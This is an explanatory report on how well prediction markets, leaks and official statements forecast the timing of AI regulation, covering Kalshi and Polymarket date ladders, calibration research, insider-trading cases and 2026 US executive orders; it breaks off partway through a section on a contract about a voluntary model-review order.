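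The top row applies only if officials cannot move the date by themselves. The EU had to amend the AI Act to postpone its high-risk duties. An agency can drop a date in its own rule much faster, and Revesz notes that new administrations have often suspended the effective dates of rules they inherited. Companies were due to start complying with the Biden chip rule on 15 May 2025, but Commerce announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule.

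## How accurate are prediction markets about dates?

Prediction markets did well on the 2024 US elections and on interest-rate decisions, but they are much better at predicting whether something will happen than when. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) found that only about one eighth of the information in Polymarket's prices concerned the date of an event. The study covered wars and diplomacy, not regulation. The few contracts on AI laws have traded so little that a few hundred dollars can move the price by several points.

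### From prices to an arrival curve

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The two main markets are Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. Someone who thinks an event has a 40% chance expects to profit by buying a Yes contract below 40 cents, or by betting on No when Yes costs more. This trading pulls the price towards what traders believe, so people usually read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance.

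A single contract gives one point on the arrival curve, and a date ladder gives several. Suppose that on 1 January traders can buy three contracts on whether an agency will publish a final AI policy statement by a certain date:

| Deadline | Price | Chance of arrival in this period | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 12 cents | 12% | 0.12 / 1.00 = 12% |
| 30 June | 30 cents | 30 − 12 = 18% | 0.18 / 0.88 = 20% |
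| 31 December | 45 cents | 45 − 30 = 15% | 0.15 / 0.70 = 21% |
| Later or never | – | 55% | – |

The price for each deadline gives the probability that the statement comes by that date. Here the prices give 30% by the end of June and 45% by the end of the year, so if the statement comes this year, the chance that it comes by the end of June is 30/45, or 67%. For a date between two deadlines, Fan and colleagues assume a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of the statement coming on a given day, if it hasn't come already, is the same every day. This gives about 22% by mid-May.

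A contract with a later deadline should never cost less than one with an earlier deadline, because a statement published by June has also been published by December. If the December contract cost 28 cents and the June contract 30, a trader could buy December Yes for 28 cents and June No for 70. At least one of them must pay $1, so the trader would make at least 2 cents. Fan and colleagues found a later contract more than 2 cents cheaper than an earlier one on only 0.6% of the days they examined.

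Prices on a ladder should also fall when nothing happens. If 31 March passes without a statement and nothing else changes, the June contract should drop from 30 cents to (0.30 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12), or about 20 cents. Two papers on detecting early information in prices allow for this decline. *ForesightFlow* (2026) assumes a constant hazard rate, and *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) lets the rate change over time. A falling price reflects bad news about the decision only if it falls faster than the passage of time alone would explain.

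### Do events happen as often as prices imply?

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) gives the most detailed answer, comparing prices with outcomes for 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts. The data cover Kalshi from July 2021 and Polymarket from March 2023, both through the end of 2025. Le sorted the Kalshi trades into 216 groups by subject, time left until the contract closed, and trade size, excluding prices below 5 cents or above 95.

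For each group, Le estimated how the price relates to the real chance of a Yes. The method uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The relation is

real odds = eᵃ × (odds from the price)ᵇ

If a is 0 and b is 1, prices are perfectly calibrated. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so cheap contracts pay out less often than their price implies and expensive ones more often. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme.

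Political contracts had by far the worst calibration. When they traded at 75 cents, the event happened about 89% of the time, compared with 77% to 78% for sports and finance and 69% for weather. The table gives b for political contracts on both markets. It leaves out the last three hours because the Polymarket trade times are too imprecise for that period.

| Time until the contract closed | Kalshi | Polymarket |
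|---|---|---|
| 3–6 hours | 1.32 | 1.51 |
| 6–12 hours | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| 12–24 hours | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| 1–2 days | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| 2 days to 1 week | 1.83 | 2.08 |
| 1 week to 1 month | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Over a month | 1.73 | 1.08 |

Calibration also varies with time to closing in other subjects. Sports prices were close to calibrated in the last two days before closing, with b between 0.90 and 1.10, but b rose to 1.74 for contracts more than a month from closing. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days.

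In political markets on Kalshi, prices were less accurate in large trades than in small ones. The value of b was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts. This is surprising because people who bet more might be expected to know more. The gap remained after Le accounted for many trades being on the same event, but its size is very uncertain. On Polymarket the gap was smaller and could be due to chance. Le suggests that traders with strong and opposing political convictions may keep prices near the middle, but the data can't confirm this.

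The formula corrects a price by raising its odds to the power b. Le gives the example of a political contract at 70 cents a week before it closes, for which b is 1.83 and the corrected probability is 83%. Contracts on distant decisions are usually cheaper. For one at 20 cents with more than a month to go, Kalshi's b of 1.73 turns the odds of 0.25 into 0.25^1.73 = 0.091, a probability of 0.091/1.091, or 8%. Polymarket's b of 1.08 gives 18%.

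The example sets a to zero, which is about its average for political contracts on Kalshi. In individual groups, a was typically about 0.2 above or below zero, which would change the 8% to between 7% and 10%. Le estimates that about half of the variation between the 216 groups is noise.

Forecasts of executive action face a bigger problem, because Le's political category includes elections, and contracts about the Trump administration behaved differently, with b ranging from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on the time left. Across that range, a price of 20 cents would mean a probability anywhere from 32% to 9%. Le also measures time back from when each contract closed, and a forecaster can't know that date in advance if the contract closes as soon as the decision arrives. The correction is therefore a reason to doubt low-priced political contracts on Kalshi, not a formula for every AI contract.

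### The 2024 elections and thin markets

Elections provide the best-known evidence that markets are accurate. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored Kalshi's prices against three poll-based forecasting models over the last month of the 2024 campaign. The table compares Kalshi's daily Brier scores (lower is better) with those of the best model.

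| Contests | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi | Best poll model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.241 |
| Presidency, by state and district | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| 19 Senate seats | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

Kalshi's prices were more accurate than the models in races with a lot of money at stake and less accurate in races with little. Betting on the FiveThirtyEight model's forecasts against Kalshi's prices in the House districts would have made 58 cents for every dollar staked. Crane and Strumpf attribute the difference to active traders, who set accurate prices as they look for profit but have little reason to take part in a market with little money. Traders with more than 100 trades made up 93% of Kalshi's election volume. PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219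 on the national race, worse than the four markets without such a cap but better than the models.

The House contracts traded for only six days, though, and Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that this is too short a period to tell the effect of thin trading from a bad week. The national result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns a single outcome. The markets gave Trump a higher chance than the models did throughout the month, so they were bound to score better once he won.

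Other evidence on trading volume is mixed. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) covered 5,703 settled contracts on subjects that could inform decisions, such as wars and tariffs. More trading went with better accuracy for contracts that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but not reliably for shorter ones. Most AI policy contracts run for months, so volume probably matters for them.

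These election results do not show that markets predict regulatory dates accurately. The law fixes election day, so traders only have to predict who will win, and they have polls to help them. Traders betting on when the FTC will adopt its AI policy statement have no fixed date or polls to work from, and there are very few of them.

### Contracts with deadlines

Fan and colleagues address timing more directly. They collected Polymarket contracts on whether a geopolitical event will happen by a certain date, and grouped 1,551 of them into 338 ladders, each made up of contracts on the same event with different deadlines. They treated each ladder's daily prices as an arrival curve, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each date. They then scored separately how well the curve forecast whether the event would happen and when.

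One test of the timing forecasts compared each curve with one that had the same total probability but spread it evenly over the days until the last deadline. Prices beat the even spread by 9%, with an uncertainty range of −7% to 26%, so they may not have beaten it. Prices beat a base rate by 28% when forecasting whether the event would happen. Almost all the information about timing came from days when traders already thought the event more likely than not.

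A week before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, traders expected a strike during the year but not within the week. The contract for a strike by 28 February traded at 20 cents, the one for 31 March at 63 and the one for 31 December at 75. In mid-January they had expected a strike too early, when the contract for a strike by 31 January reached 78 cents and no strike came.

For 50 events with a ladder, Fan and colleagues looked at prices one day before the event and took the first deadline trading at 50 cents or more as the implied date. In eight cases, no deadline had reached 50 cents. In the other 42, the implied date fell a median of 18 days after the event. Some of this error comes from the spacing of the deadlines. If they are a month apart, the implied date can easily be two weeks off even when traders have a good idea of the timing.

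In another of their results, the most heavily traded contract stood at 50 cents or more one day beforehand for only 56% of 193 unscheduled events that happened, compared with all 51 central bank decisions. This result is less bad than it sounds, because central banks announce their meeting dates in advance, and a sample made up only of events that happened will always include some that had a low price for good reason.

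Prices a day beforehand varied a lot by kind of event. The median was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, 76 cents for sanctions and diplomatic measures, and 32 cents for military strikes and ceasefires. Sanctions are the closest to AI rules, since officials draft both over weeks or months. That gives some hope that market prices can predict regulations, but it is based on 18 events.

Using the whole ladder of deadlines helps most with near-term forecasts. Fan and colleagues compared four ways of forecasting whether an event would happen within seven days, which it did in 3.9% of cases. Estimating the seven-day chance from the whole curve gave the best warnings, and a machine-learning model trained on other ladders did no better. Using only the price of the last deadline gave the worst warnings. The fourth method, using the price of the nearest contract with at least seven days left,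 had a Brier score of 0.062, against 0.033 for the curve (lower is better). Forecasting 3.9% every time would have scored 0.038. The single contract did worse than that because its deadline was often weeks away, so its price included the chance that the event would happen after the seven days.

Of all the Yes/No contracts that Polymarket had settled by September 2026, 74% resolved No. These include contracts on sports and cryptocurrency prices, so the figure is not a base rate for government decisions. About a third of the daily observations in the geopolitical ladders came from ladders whose event happened by the last deadline. Counting by day gives more weight to ladders that ran longer.

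### Contracts on AI laws

In 2025 Polymarket ran a contract on whether the United States would enact an AI safety bill that year. It would resolve Yes if, by 31 December, a bill became law that banned certain AI systems, limited how developers train them, restricted what they may do, or required human oversight. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, counted $110,000 of trading by 499 people, while Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* put the total at $128,900. The contract resolved No.

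Its successor covers the same question for 2026. According to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, it traded at 30 cents on 18 May 2026, after $98,200 of total trading. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* lists a price of 9 cents and total trading of $99,000 on 3 June. The price fell by more than two-thirds in 16 days on only around $1,000 of trading. Orrery's *The market moved* records a one-day fall of 7 cents on $151.51 of trading.

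The $99,000 total is more than three times the 2025 median for policy contracts, which was $30,000 by Asterisk's count, but it covers many months. On 18 May the offers to buy and sell came to only $1,900. That amount determines how easily one person can move the price, and it limits what an expert could earn by correcting a wrong price. The fall to 9 cents may reflect real news from Congress, but it could equally be the opinion of one or two people.

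Kalshi's contract for 2026 has had even less trading, with $7,123 by 3 June according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*. It also covers slightly different laws from Polymarket's. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* lists Kalshi's rules, under which a law that stops Americans using foreign language models would count. Polymarket's list does not mention foreign models, so a ban on Chinese AI systems would settle the Kalshi contract but might be disputed on Polymarket. Forecasters should check the rules before comparing the two prices.

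Some laws that mention AI don't count for either market. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Robinhood's contract *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* carried a note about the act but still traded at 1 cent.

Platforms without money have asked similar questions:

| Question | Platform | Participation | Forecast | Result |
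|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety bill in 2025 | Polymarket | $110,000 to $129,000 | – | No |
| Law regulating AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | Volunteers | 1% at the close | No |
| AI safety bill in 2026 | Polymarket | $99,000 | 9% on 3 June 2026 | Ends 31 December |
| AI safety law or executive order in 2026 | Metaculus | 820 forecasters | 21%, late June 2026 or after | Ends 31 December |

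The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* excluded executive orders, agency rules under existing laws, and funding for research. The crowd's final forecast of 1% was right, but it came just before the deadline, when it was clear that no bill was close to passing. A forecast made a year ahead would be a much better test of skill.

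On Metaculus, a forecasting site where people make predictions without betting, the forecast for *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was 21%. This should be higher than Polymarket's forecast because an executive order would count too. It was still 21% after Trump signed the June order on testing AI models, and one commenter on the page cited a "watered down" order as a reason for a lower forecast. Forecasters evidently did not think the order met the criteria.

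Two questions have been settled, both as No. Someone who always predicted "no new AI law" would have been right both times, so these results can't show whether the forecasters are good at timing.

### When the rules decide the outcome

A contract pays out according to its resolution criteria, which may not match what a trader meant to bet on. In the spring of 2026, Polymarket ran a contract on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale in a filing on 1 June. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reported that Polymarket added a note to the contract that day saying that confirmation after the deadline did not count.

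On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, and it stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on disputed outcomes. Traders twice disputed the proposed outcome of No, and on 3 June 98.6% of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). One trader claimed to have lost $500,000 by betting on Yes on 1 June, while the contract was still open. Galaxy Research, an analysis firm, argued that platforms should set final criteria when a contract opens, because traders had "correctly predicted the future" and lost anyway.

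Government decisions have the same problem. An official called the framework for testing AI models final on 3 August 2026, two days after its deadline. If officials had finished it on 31 July, a contract with the same deadline would pay out if its rules used the date of the event, but not if they used the date of confirmation. The difference matters most for decisions made close to the deadline, and agencies often finish at the last minute. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a decision comes by the deadline, including a 5% chance that it comes in the last days and nobody confirms it in time. A $1 contract that requires confirmation by the deadline is then worth 35 cents.

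Traders can also disagree about what counts as the event. Polymarket opened its new US platform to a small group of testers in November 2025. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that traders, who had bet more than $59 million on whether the platform would launch that year, disagreed about whether this was a launch. An agency that publishes a draft, or shows a document only to a few companies, would cause the same disagreement.

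### Money tied up until a distant date

Traders who buy a contract usually have to sell it to someone else or wait until it settles to get their money back. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) shows that this affects prices. For months, No cost about 96 cents on Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Buying No would earn about 4.2%, but only after most of a year, and traders could earn a similar return elsewhere with less trouble. The price therefore didn't mean that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

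Gebele and Matthes treat the price as the probability multiplied by a discount D, which gets smaller as the wait gets longer:

price = probability × D, where D = 1 / (1 + r)^(days left / 365)

Here r is the yearly return that traders want for locking up their money. Gebele and Matthes estimated an average r of 3.1% to 6.9%, depending on the method, from contracts that were almost certain to pay out. These contracts looked more underpriced the further away their settlement was, and adjusting for r removed 48% to 88% of that effect.

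The AI safety contract is a good test case because No cost 91 cents on 3 June, with 211 days to go. With an r of 4.4%, D is 0.976 and the probability of No is 0.91/0.976, or 93%. The probability of a new law is then 7% instead of 9%, or 5% with the highest estimate of r. The adjustment is only 2 to 4 percentage points, but that is between a fifth and almost half of the price of a contract this cheap. It matters much less for a contract priced near 50 cents.

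How much to adjust depends on the platform. Kalshi pays interest on money held in contracts, and its near-certain contracts trade closer to $1. Polymarket pays 4% a year on some long-running contracts, so their prices need little or no adjustment. The discount also overlaps with Le's correction, because money tied up for months is one likely reason distant prices are too close to 50%. Applying both to the same price would probably correct part of the error twice.

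## What do leaks reveal about timing?

A leak is information about a planned decision that comes from unnamed insiders or an unpublished draft. Forecasters usually learn more from leaks about what a government is planning than about when it will act. Trump's order on state AI laws leaked 22 days before he signed it. The draft included the main parts of the order but no signing date, and two days after the leak, insiders said the order was on hold. The accurate public statement about timing came from Trump himself, three days before the signing.

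### Kinds of leak

A leaked draft is good evidence that a decision is under way, because somebody has done the work of writing it. Readers also learn which agencies would have to act and how long they would have, but seldom when the decision will come. A government can hold a finished text for months or drop it.

An insider's account that officials are considering a decision is weaker evidence, because governments consider many things they never do. The reporter's choice of words also matters. In November 2025, Reuters' *Trump considering executive order to preempt state AI laws* (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *State AI Laws to Be Targeted in Trump Executive Order* (2025) both described a leaked draft of the order. Reuters wrote that Trump was considering it, while Bloomberg Government wrote that he was preparing to sign it. People who read only one of the stories could have reached very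 different probabilities depending on which they read, although the evidence behind both was much the same.

A date leaked by an insider usually reflects the government's internal plan, so it is likely to be too early for the same reasons as officials' published dates. It can also become outdated without warning, because officials who never announced a date don't have to announce a change.

Officials sometimes leak a plan on purpose to see who objects. Journalists call this a trial balloon. Whether the plan goes ahead then depends on the reaction, so a forecaster should watch the reaction more closely than the leak. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a leak was deliberate. Hendrix (2025), in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, reported that the administration circulated the draft on 19 November, the day after Trump complained on social media about overregulation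 by the states. That looks like a trial balloon, but the White House may have sent the draft to many offices for comment, and one of them may have passed it to reporters.

### Why leaks are hard to score

Nobody appears to have published a count of leaked draft executive orders that presidents later signed. The main obstacle is that reporters cover a signing but rarely go back to a plan that quietly died. Suppose a forecaster gives an order a 10% chance of being signed in the next three months, and then a draft leaks. Suppose also that drafts leak for 40% of the orders that presidents do sign. The forecaster still needs to know how often drafts leak for orders that they don't sign. If the answer is 5%, the chance rises to

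(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 47%

If it is 20%, the chance rises only to 18%. These numbers are invented, but the most important one is the hardest to find in news archives.

A leak can also change the decision it describes. Opponents who learn of a plan early have time to lobby against it, and officials may then soften it, delay it or give it up. A report that was accurate when published can therefore fail to match what happens, and it isn't obvious whether a scorer should count it as accurate.

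### What happened to 501 merger rumours

The best-measured analogue comes from business news. *Rumor Has It* (Ahern and Sosyura, 2015) traces 501 takeover rumours published between 2000 and 2011 to the first article that reported each one. It counts a rumour as accurate if a public bid followed within a year, whether or not the sale went through. The study started with rumours and then looked for bids, so its sample includes rumours that no bid followed.

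Bids followed 167 of the rumours (33%). The shares that came true within one month, six months and a year give an arrival curve:

| Time since the rumour | Came true so far | Chance in this period, if not before | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 15.8% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Months 2–6 | 27.5% | 13.9% | 2.9% |
| Months 7–12 | 33.3% | 8.0% | 1.4% |

Nearly half of the merger rumours that came true did so in the first month. A rumour with no bid after a month had a 21% chance of coming true in the rest of the year, and that chance fell to 8% after six months without a bid. Overdue clean air rules showed the opposite pattern. If leaks of government decisions resemble merger rumours, forecasters should lower their probabilities quickly when no decision follows.

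Details were harder to get right. Only 15% of the rumours named the true bidder, and 8.4% both named it and came true within a month.

Ahern and Sosyura also found that rumours came true more often when the article gave a price, listed possible bidders or reported that talks were under way, and less often when it relied on words such as "maybe" and "appears". Rumours about famous companies came true less often, which suggests that newspapers print weaker stories when many readers will be interested. Reporters who specialised in the company's industry were more accurate. Dennis Berman of the Wall Street Journal had the most scoops, 24, and was right about 62.5% of them. Anonymous sourcing made no measurable difference, but 92% of sources were anonymous, which left few named sources for comparison. Investors trusted the rumours too much. The average company's shares rose 4.3% relative to the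 market on the day of the story and lost 1.4% over the next ten days.

A leaked draft order probably has a better than 33% chance of being signed, because about half of the merger articles were speculation that reported no talks, and a drafted order is further along than that. The size of the difference is unknown, and a famous subject such as Trump and AI may attract weak stories, as famous companies do.

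### The order on state AI laws

The leaked draft was accurate about the main parts of the order. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* published the full text, dated 19 November, which created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Duball, in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, noted a task with a 90-day deadline, and Reuters reported that the government would withhold federal funds from states. The signed order kept all of these but changed the title from "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" to the milder "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence".

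Asked about the draft, a White House official said that talk of executive orders was speculation until an official announcement. Forecasters can ignore such a reply, because an official could give it whether the president will sign the order next week or has abandoned it.

On Friday 21 November, Reuters' *White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws* (2025) quoted two sources who said the White House had put the draft order on hold. Trump signed it 20 days later. The sources may well have been right, since a pause can be temporary. A forecaster who took "on hold" to mean cancelled would have missed the order, while reading "preparing to sign" as within a week would have put the signing about two weeks too early.

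Trump then announced the timing himself, writing on Monday 8 December, "I will be doing a ONE RULE Executive Order this week", as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He’ll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025) reported. He signed it that Thursday. Such a promise deserves more trust than most official dates because the president needs nobody else's approval to sign, but he could still have changed his mind, as he did hours before a planned signing in May 2026. On 9 December, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Preemption Order to Threaten Boldest State Law Efforts* (2025) was still using the November draft to explain what the order would do. The best forecast that week would have used the leaked draft to predict the order's content and Trump's statement to predict when he would sign it.

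### The Digital Omnibus

The leaks of the EU's Digital Omnibus, the package that postponed parts of the AI Act, revealed little about timing because the Commission had already planned a date. *EU weighs targeted delays to AI Act as draft outlines grace periods*, from the news aggregator Particle News, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would present the package on 19 November 2025. A Commission spokesman said then that no decision had been taken. The package came out on the planned day.

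The leaked dates inside the package were less accurate. On 10 November, nine days before publication, CMS's *EU’s ‘Digital Omnibus on AI’ points to pragmatic fixes* (2025) described a leaked working draft that gave AI systems already on the market an extra year to start marking the content they generate in a machine-readable way. The published proposal allowed six months, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes*, and legislators later cut that to four. Observers had also expected a general one-year delay for high-risk AI, but CMS noted afterwards that the Commission did not propose one. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) put the longest possible delay under the Commission's plan at 16 months.

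| | Before publication | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the proposal | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | – |
| Existing systems must mark AI content | August 2027 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk duties | One year later | Up to 16 months later | 16 months later |

The leaks were right that the Commission would offer more time, but wrong about how much. A company that planned around the leaked date for marking content would have been ready eight months too late. In the US order, by contrast, the leaked 90-day deadline survived. One likely reason is that an executive order has a single signer, while the Omnibus still had to go through the Commission's final edits, Parliament and the Council. A draft leaked early in a long process is better evidence of a law's direction than of its dates.

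### Leaks through prices

People with inside knowledge can also reveal it by betting. The best-known case concerns the US capture of former Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. In April, prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army special forces soldier who had helped plan the operation. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and bet about $33,034 on contracts with a 31 January deadline, including one on whether Maduro would be out of power. He allegedly made $409,881. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 7 December 2026, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026).

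The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, also sued him. Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market* reports that, according to the complaint, he bought more than 436,000 shares of the contract on Maduro's removal and made over $404,000. Each share paid $1, so he spent about $32,000, or 7 cents a share. That price implies roughly a 7% chance of an event he was allegedly helping to plan. The Justice Department says that reports of unusual trading appeared shortly after the capture, too late to serve as a warning.

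The case matters for other government decisions because the CFTC relied on a rule against misusing government information. Van Dyke's lawyers argue that his bets were gambling and fall outside commodities law. The judge appeared sceptical at a hearing in October (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Some traders may even control the event they bet on. In July 2026 a former congressman agreed to pay $35,000 to settle charges that he had traded on an event he controlled, according to Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026).

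Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, looked for the same pattern across Polymarket. They screened more than 93,000 markets from February 2024 to February 2026 for bets that were unusually large, well timed, profitable and one-sided. The 210,718 account-market pairs they flagged won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in total. The win rate is less striking than it looks because they screened for profitable bets. Mitts told Columbia Law School (*Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*) that the analysis is a statistical screen and can't show that a trader got information improperly. He also counts people who built detailed election models as informed traders, so an informed trader isn't necessarily an insider.

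Even when insiders seem to be trading, the warning can come very late. Mitts and Ofir report that six new accounts made about $1.2 million on the US strike on Iran of 28 February 2026. One of them placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. Fan and colleagues found that the same contract had traded at 7 cents the day before. Across the unscheduled geopolitical events in their study, the proportion priced at 50 cents or more rose from 56% a day before the first report to 64% six hours before and 78% one minute before. Some of that late rise may come from earlier news reports that they missed.

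Regulatory decisions show less sign of leaking through prices. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* measures how much of a contract's rise to $1 took place before the event became public. A contract that opened at 20 cents and stood at 60 a minute before the news would score 0.5, because it had covered 40 of the 80 cents. After an adjustment for the normal fall in price as a deadline approaches, the median score for formal regulatory decisions since 2024 was −0.02, which means almost no early movement. For regulatory announcements it was −0.84, so prices had typically moved the wrong way. These medians are fragile because only 88 of 12,708 markets could be scored, and just 12 of those scores held up when the assumed time of the event changed slightly. It is also hard to determine when a decision has arrived, and two attempts to date the same formal decisions agreed on the exact day only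 36% of the time.

### Reading a sudden price move

A jump in price can come from an insider, but also from public news, a rumour or one person's hunch. Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before a single event and went quiet after it. Per dollar, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much as skilled traders did, according to crypto.news' *Polymarket's smart money is just 3% of users, study finds*. However, Fan and colleagues found that adding the recent buying of new, large or skilled accounts to current prices did not improve forecasts of whether an event would happen within three days. Either prices already reflected whatever those traders knew, or they bought too late to be useful.

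False alarms are also common. Fan and colleagues examined 180 contracts whose deadlines passed within the 90 days before an event, so all of them resolved No. Of these, 35 closed at 50 cents or more on at least one day.

A date ladder can help show what kind of news moved the price. In the invented ladder for an agency's policy statement, the March price divided by the December price shows how soon traders expect the statement if it comes this year.

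| | 31 March | 31 December | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 12 cents | 45 cents | 27% |
| Traders expect it sooner | 30 cents | 50 cents | 60% |
| Traders think it more likely | 16 cents | 60 cents | 27% |

Someone who knows the date can profit most from the contract with the earliest deadline that will still pay out, because it is the cheapest. In the Maduro and Iran cases, the suspicious bets were on contracts that expired within weeks or on the same day. If the price of the nearest contract jumps while later ones barely move, and no public news explains it, a leak about timing is more plausible than if prices rise across all deadlines.

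Price moves are useful evidence of leaks only if enough people are trading. In a market as thin as Polymarket's contract on an AI safety law, a jump of several cents may mean nothing. A flat price is also weak evidence that nothing is coming, because an official who knew that a bill was about to pass could have won a few thousand dollars there at most, and would have risked prosecution.

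## Which source did best on two US decisions in 2026?

No source did best on both decisions. Twenty-nine days before Trump signed an order on government review of new AI models, the press reported that the White House was considering one. But the planned signing date fell through, and traders disagreed about the wording of their contracts. That June, the government's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable 5 model. Eight days before the model returned, market prices pointed to a date six days too late. Insiders gave the right week four days before the return.

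### The order on reviewing AI models

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that this alarmed some federal officials, and that the White House, which had tried to minimise AI regulation, began to back some safety measures. On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order for a federal working group to review AI models before public release.

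The White House called the reports speculation, as an official had earlier said of the leaked order on state AI laws, which Trump later signed. According to Octagon AI's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* (2026), the White House added that its order would build on voluntary information sharing and would not make reviews mandatory. On 6 May, however, White House adviser Kevin Hassett compared the planned process to the approval process for new drugs. The leak correctly indicated that an order on pre-release review was coming, and the White House correctly said that the reviews would be voluntary, but neither gave a date.

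On 9 May, Kalshi's prices implied an 18% chance of an order before 1 June, 38% before 1 July and 55% before 2027. Assuming a constant hazard rate in the second half of the year, they implied a 50% chance by about 1 November. Trump signed the order on 2 June, five months earlier.

Traders had put only about $10,000 into the three contracts behind these prices, including $1,041 into the one for 1 July. The contract for 2027 rose from 37 to 66 cents on 5 May and fell to 48 the next day. Octagon AI's machine-written market pages are useful for their prices but not for their explanations, which attribute both the rise and the fall partly to the same news, a set of voluntary testing agreements between the Commerce Department and three AI companies.

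Polymarket ran a similar contract with a deadline of 31 May. It traded at 18 cents on 5 May, according to Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by May 31?* (2026), and at 21 cents around 9 May. By about 13 May it was at 11 cents, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by May 31?*, and a copy of Polymarket's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by May 31?* from about 17 May shows 12 cents. Most of the fall from 21 to 12 cents came from the approaching deadline. With a constant daily chance of an order, a price of 21 cents with 22 days left becomes 14 cents with 14 days left.

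So the price did not reflect the signing four days later. Perhaps nobody who knew about the plan was betting, or traders expected an order that would not meet the contract's terms.

### The signing that moved

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours before it, when technology leaders had already gathered at the White House (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). He said he did not like "certain aspects" of the order and worried that it would weaken American companies' lead over China. Mitchell reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) that Trump changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders.

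The failed date was still the closest known forecast made that month. It was 12 days too early, while the median from Kalshi's prices was five months too late. Treating the postponement as a cancellation would have been a mistake, as it would have been with the order on state AI laws, which Trump signed 20 days after insiders said it was on hold. Both pauses were short, but two cases are too few to show that most are.

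Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) called the 2 June signing a surprise and described the order as narrower than the earlier version, whereas Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the two nearly identical. Both descriptions are defensible, because the order kept its structure but cut the time the government would have to review a model before release from up to 90 days to 30. For a company planning a launch, that was probably the most important number in the draft. The leaked 90-day deadline in the December 2025 order had not changed by the signing, but this one did, so having only one signer does not guarantee that a leaked number will hold.

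### Did a voluntary review count?

Polymarket also had a contract on an order by 30 June. It would pay out if Trump took any executive action that "creates, authorizes, or directs" a federal process for reviewing the public release of new AI models. A process that applied to only some models, such as those that met certain criteria, would count.

The price jumped 76 cents in an hour to 94 cents at noon in Washington on 2 June, according to Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30?* (2026). It was 69 cents an hour later and 60 cents on the morning of 4 June.

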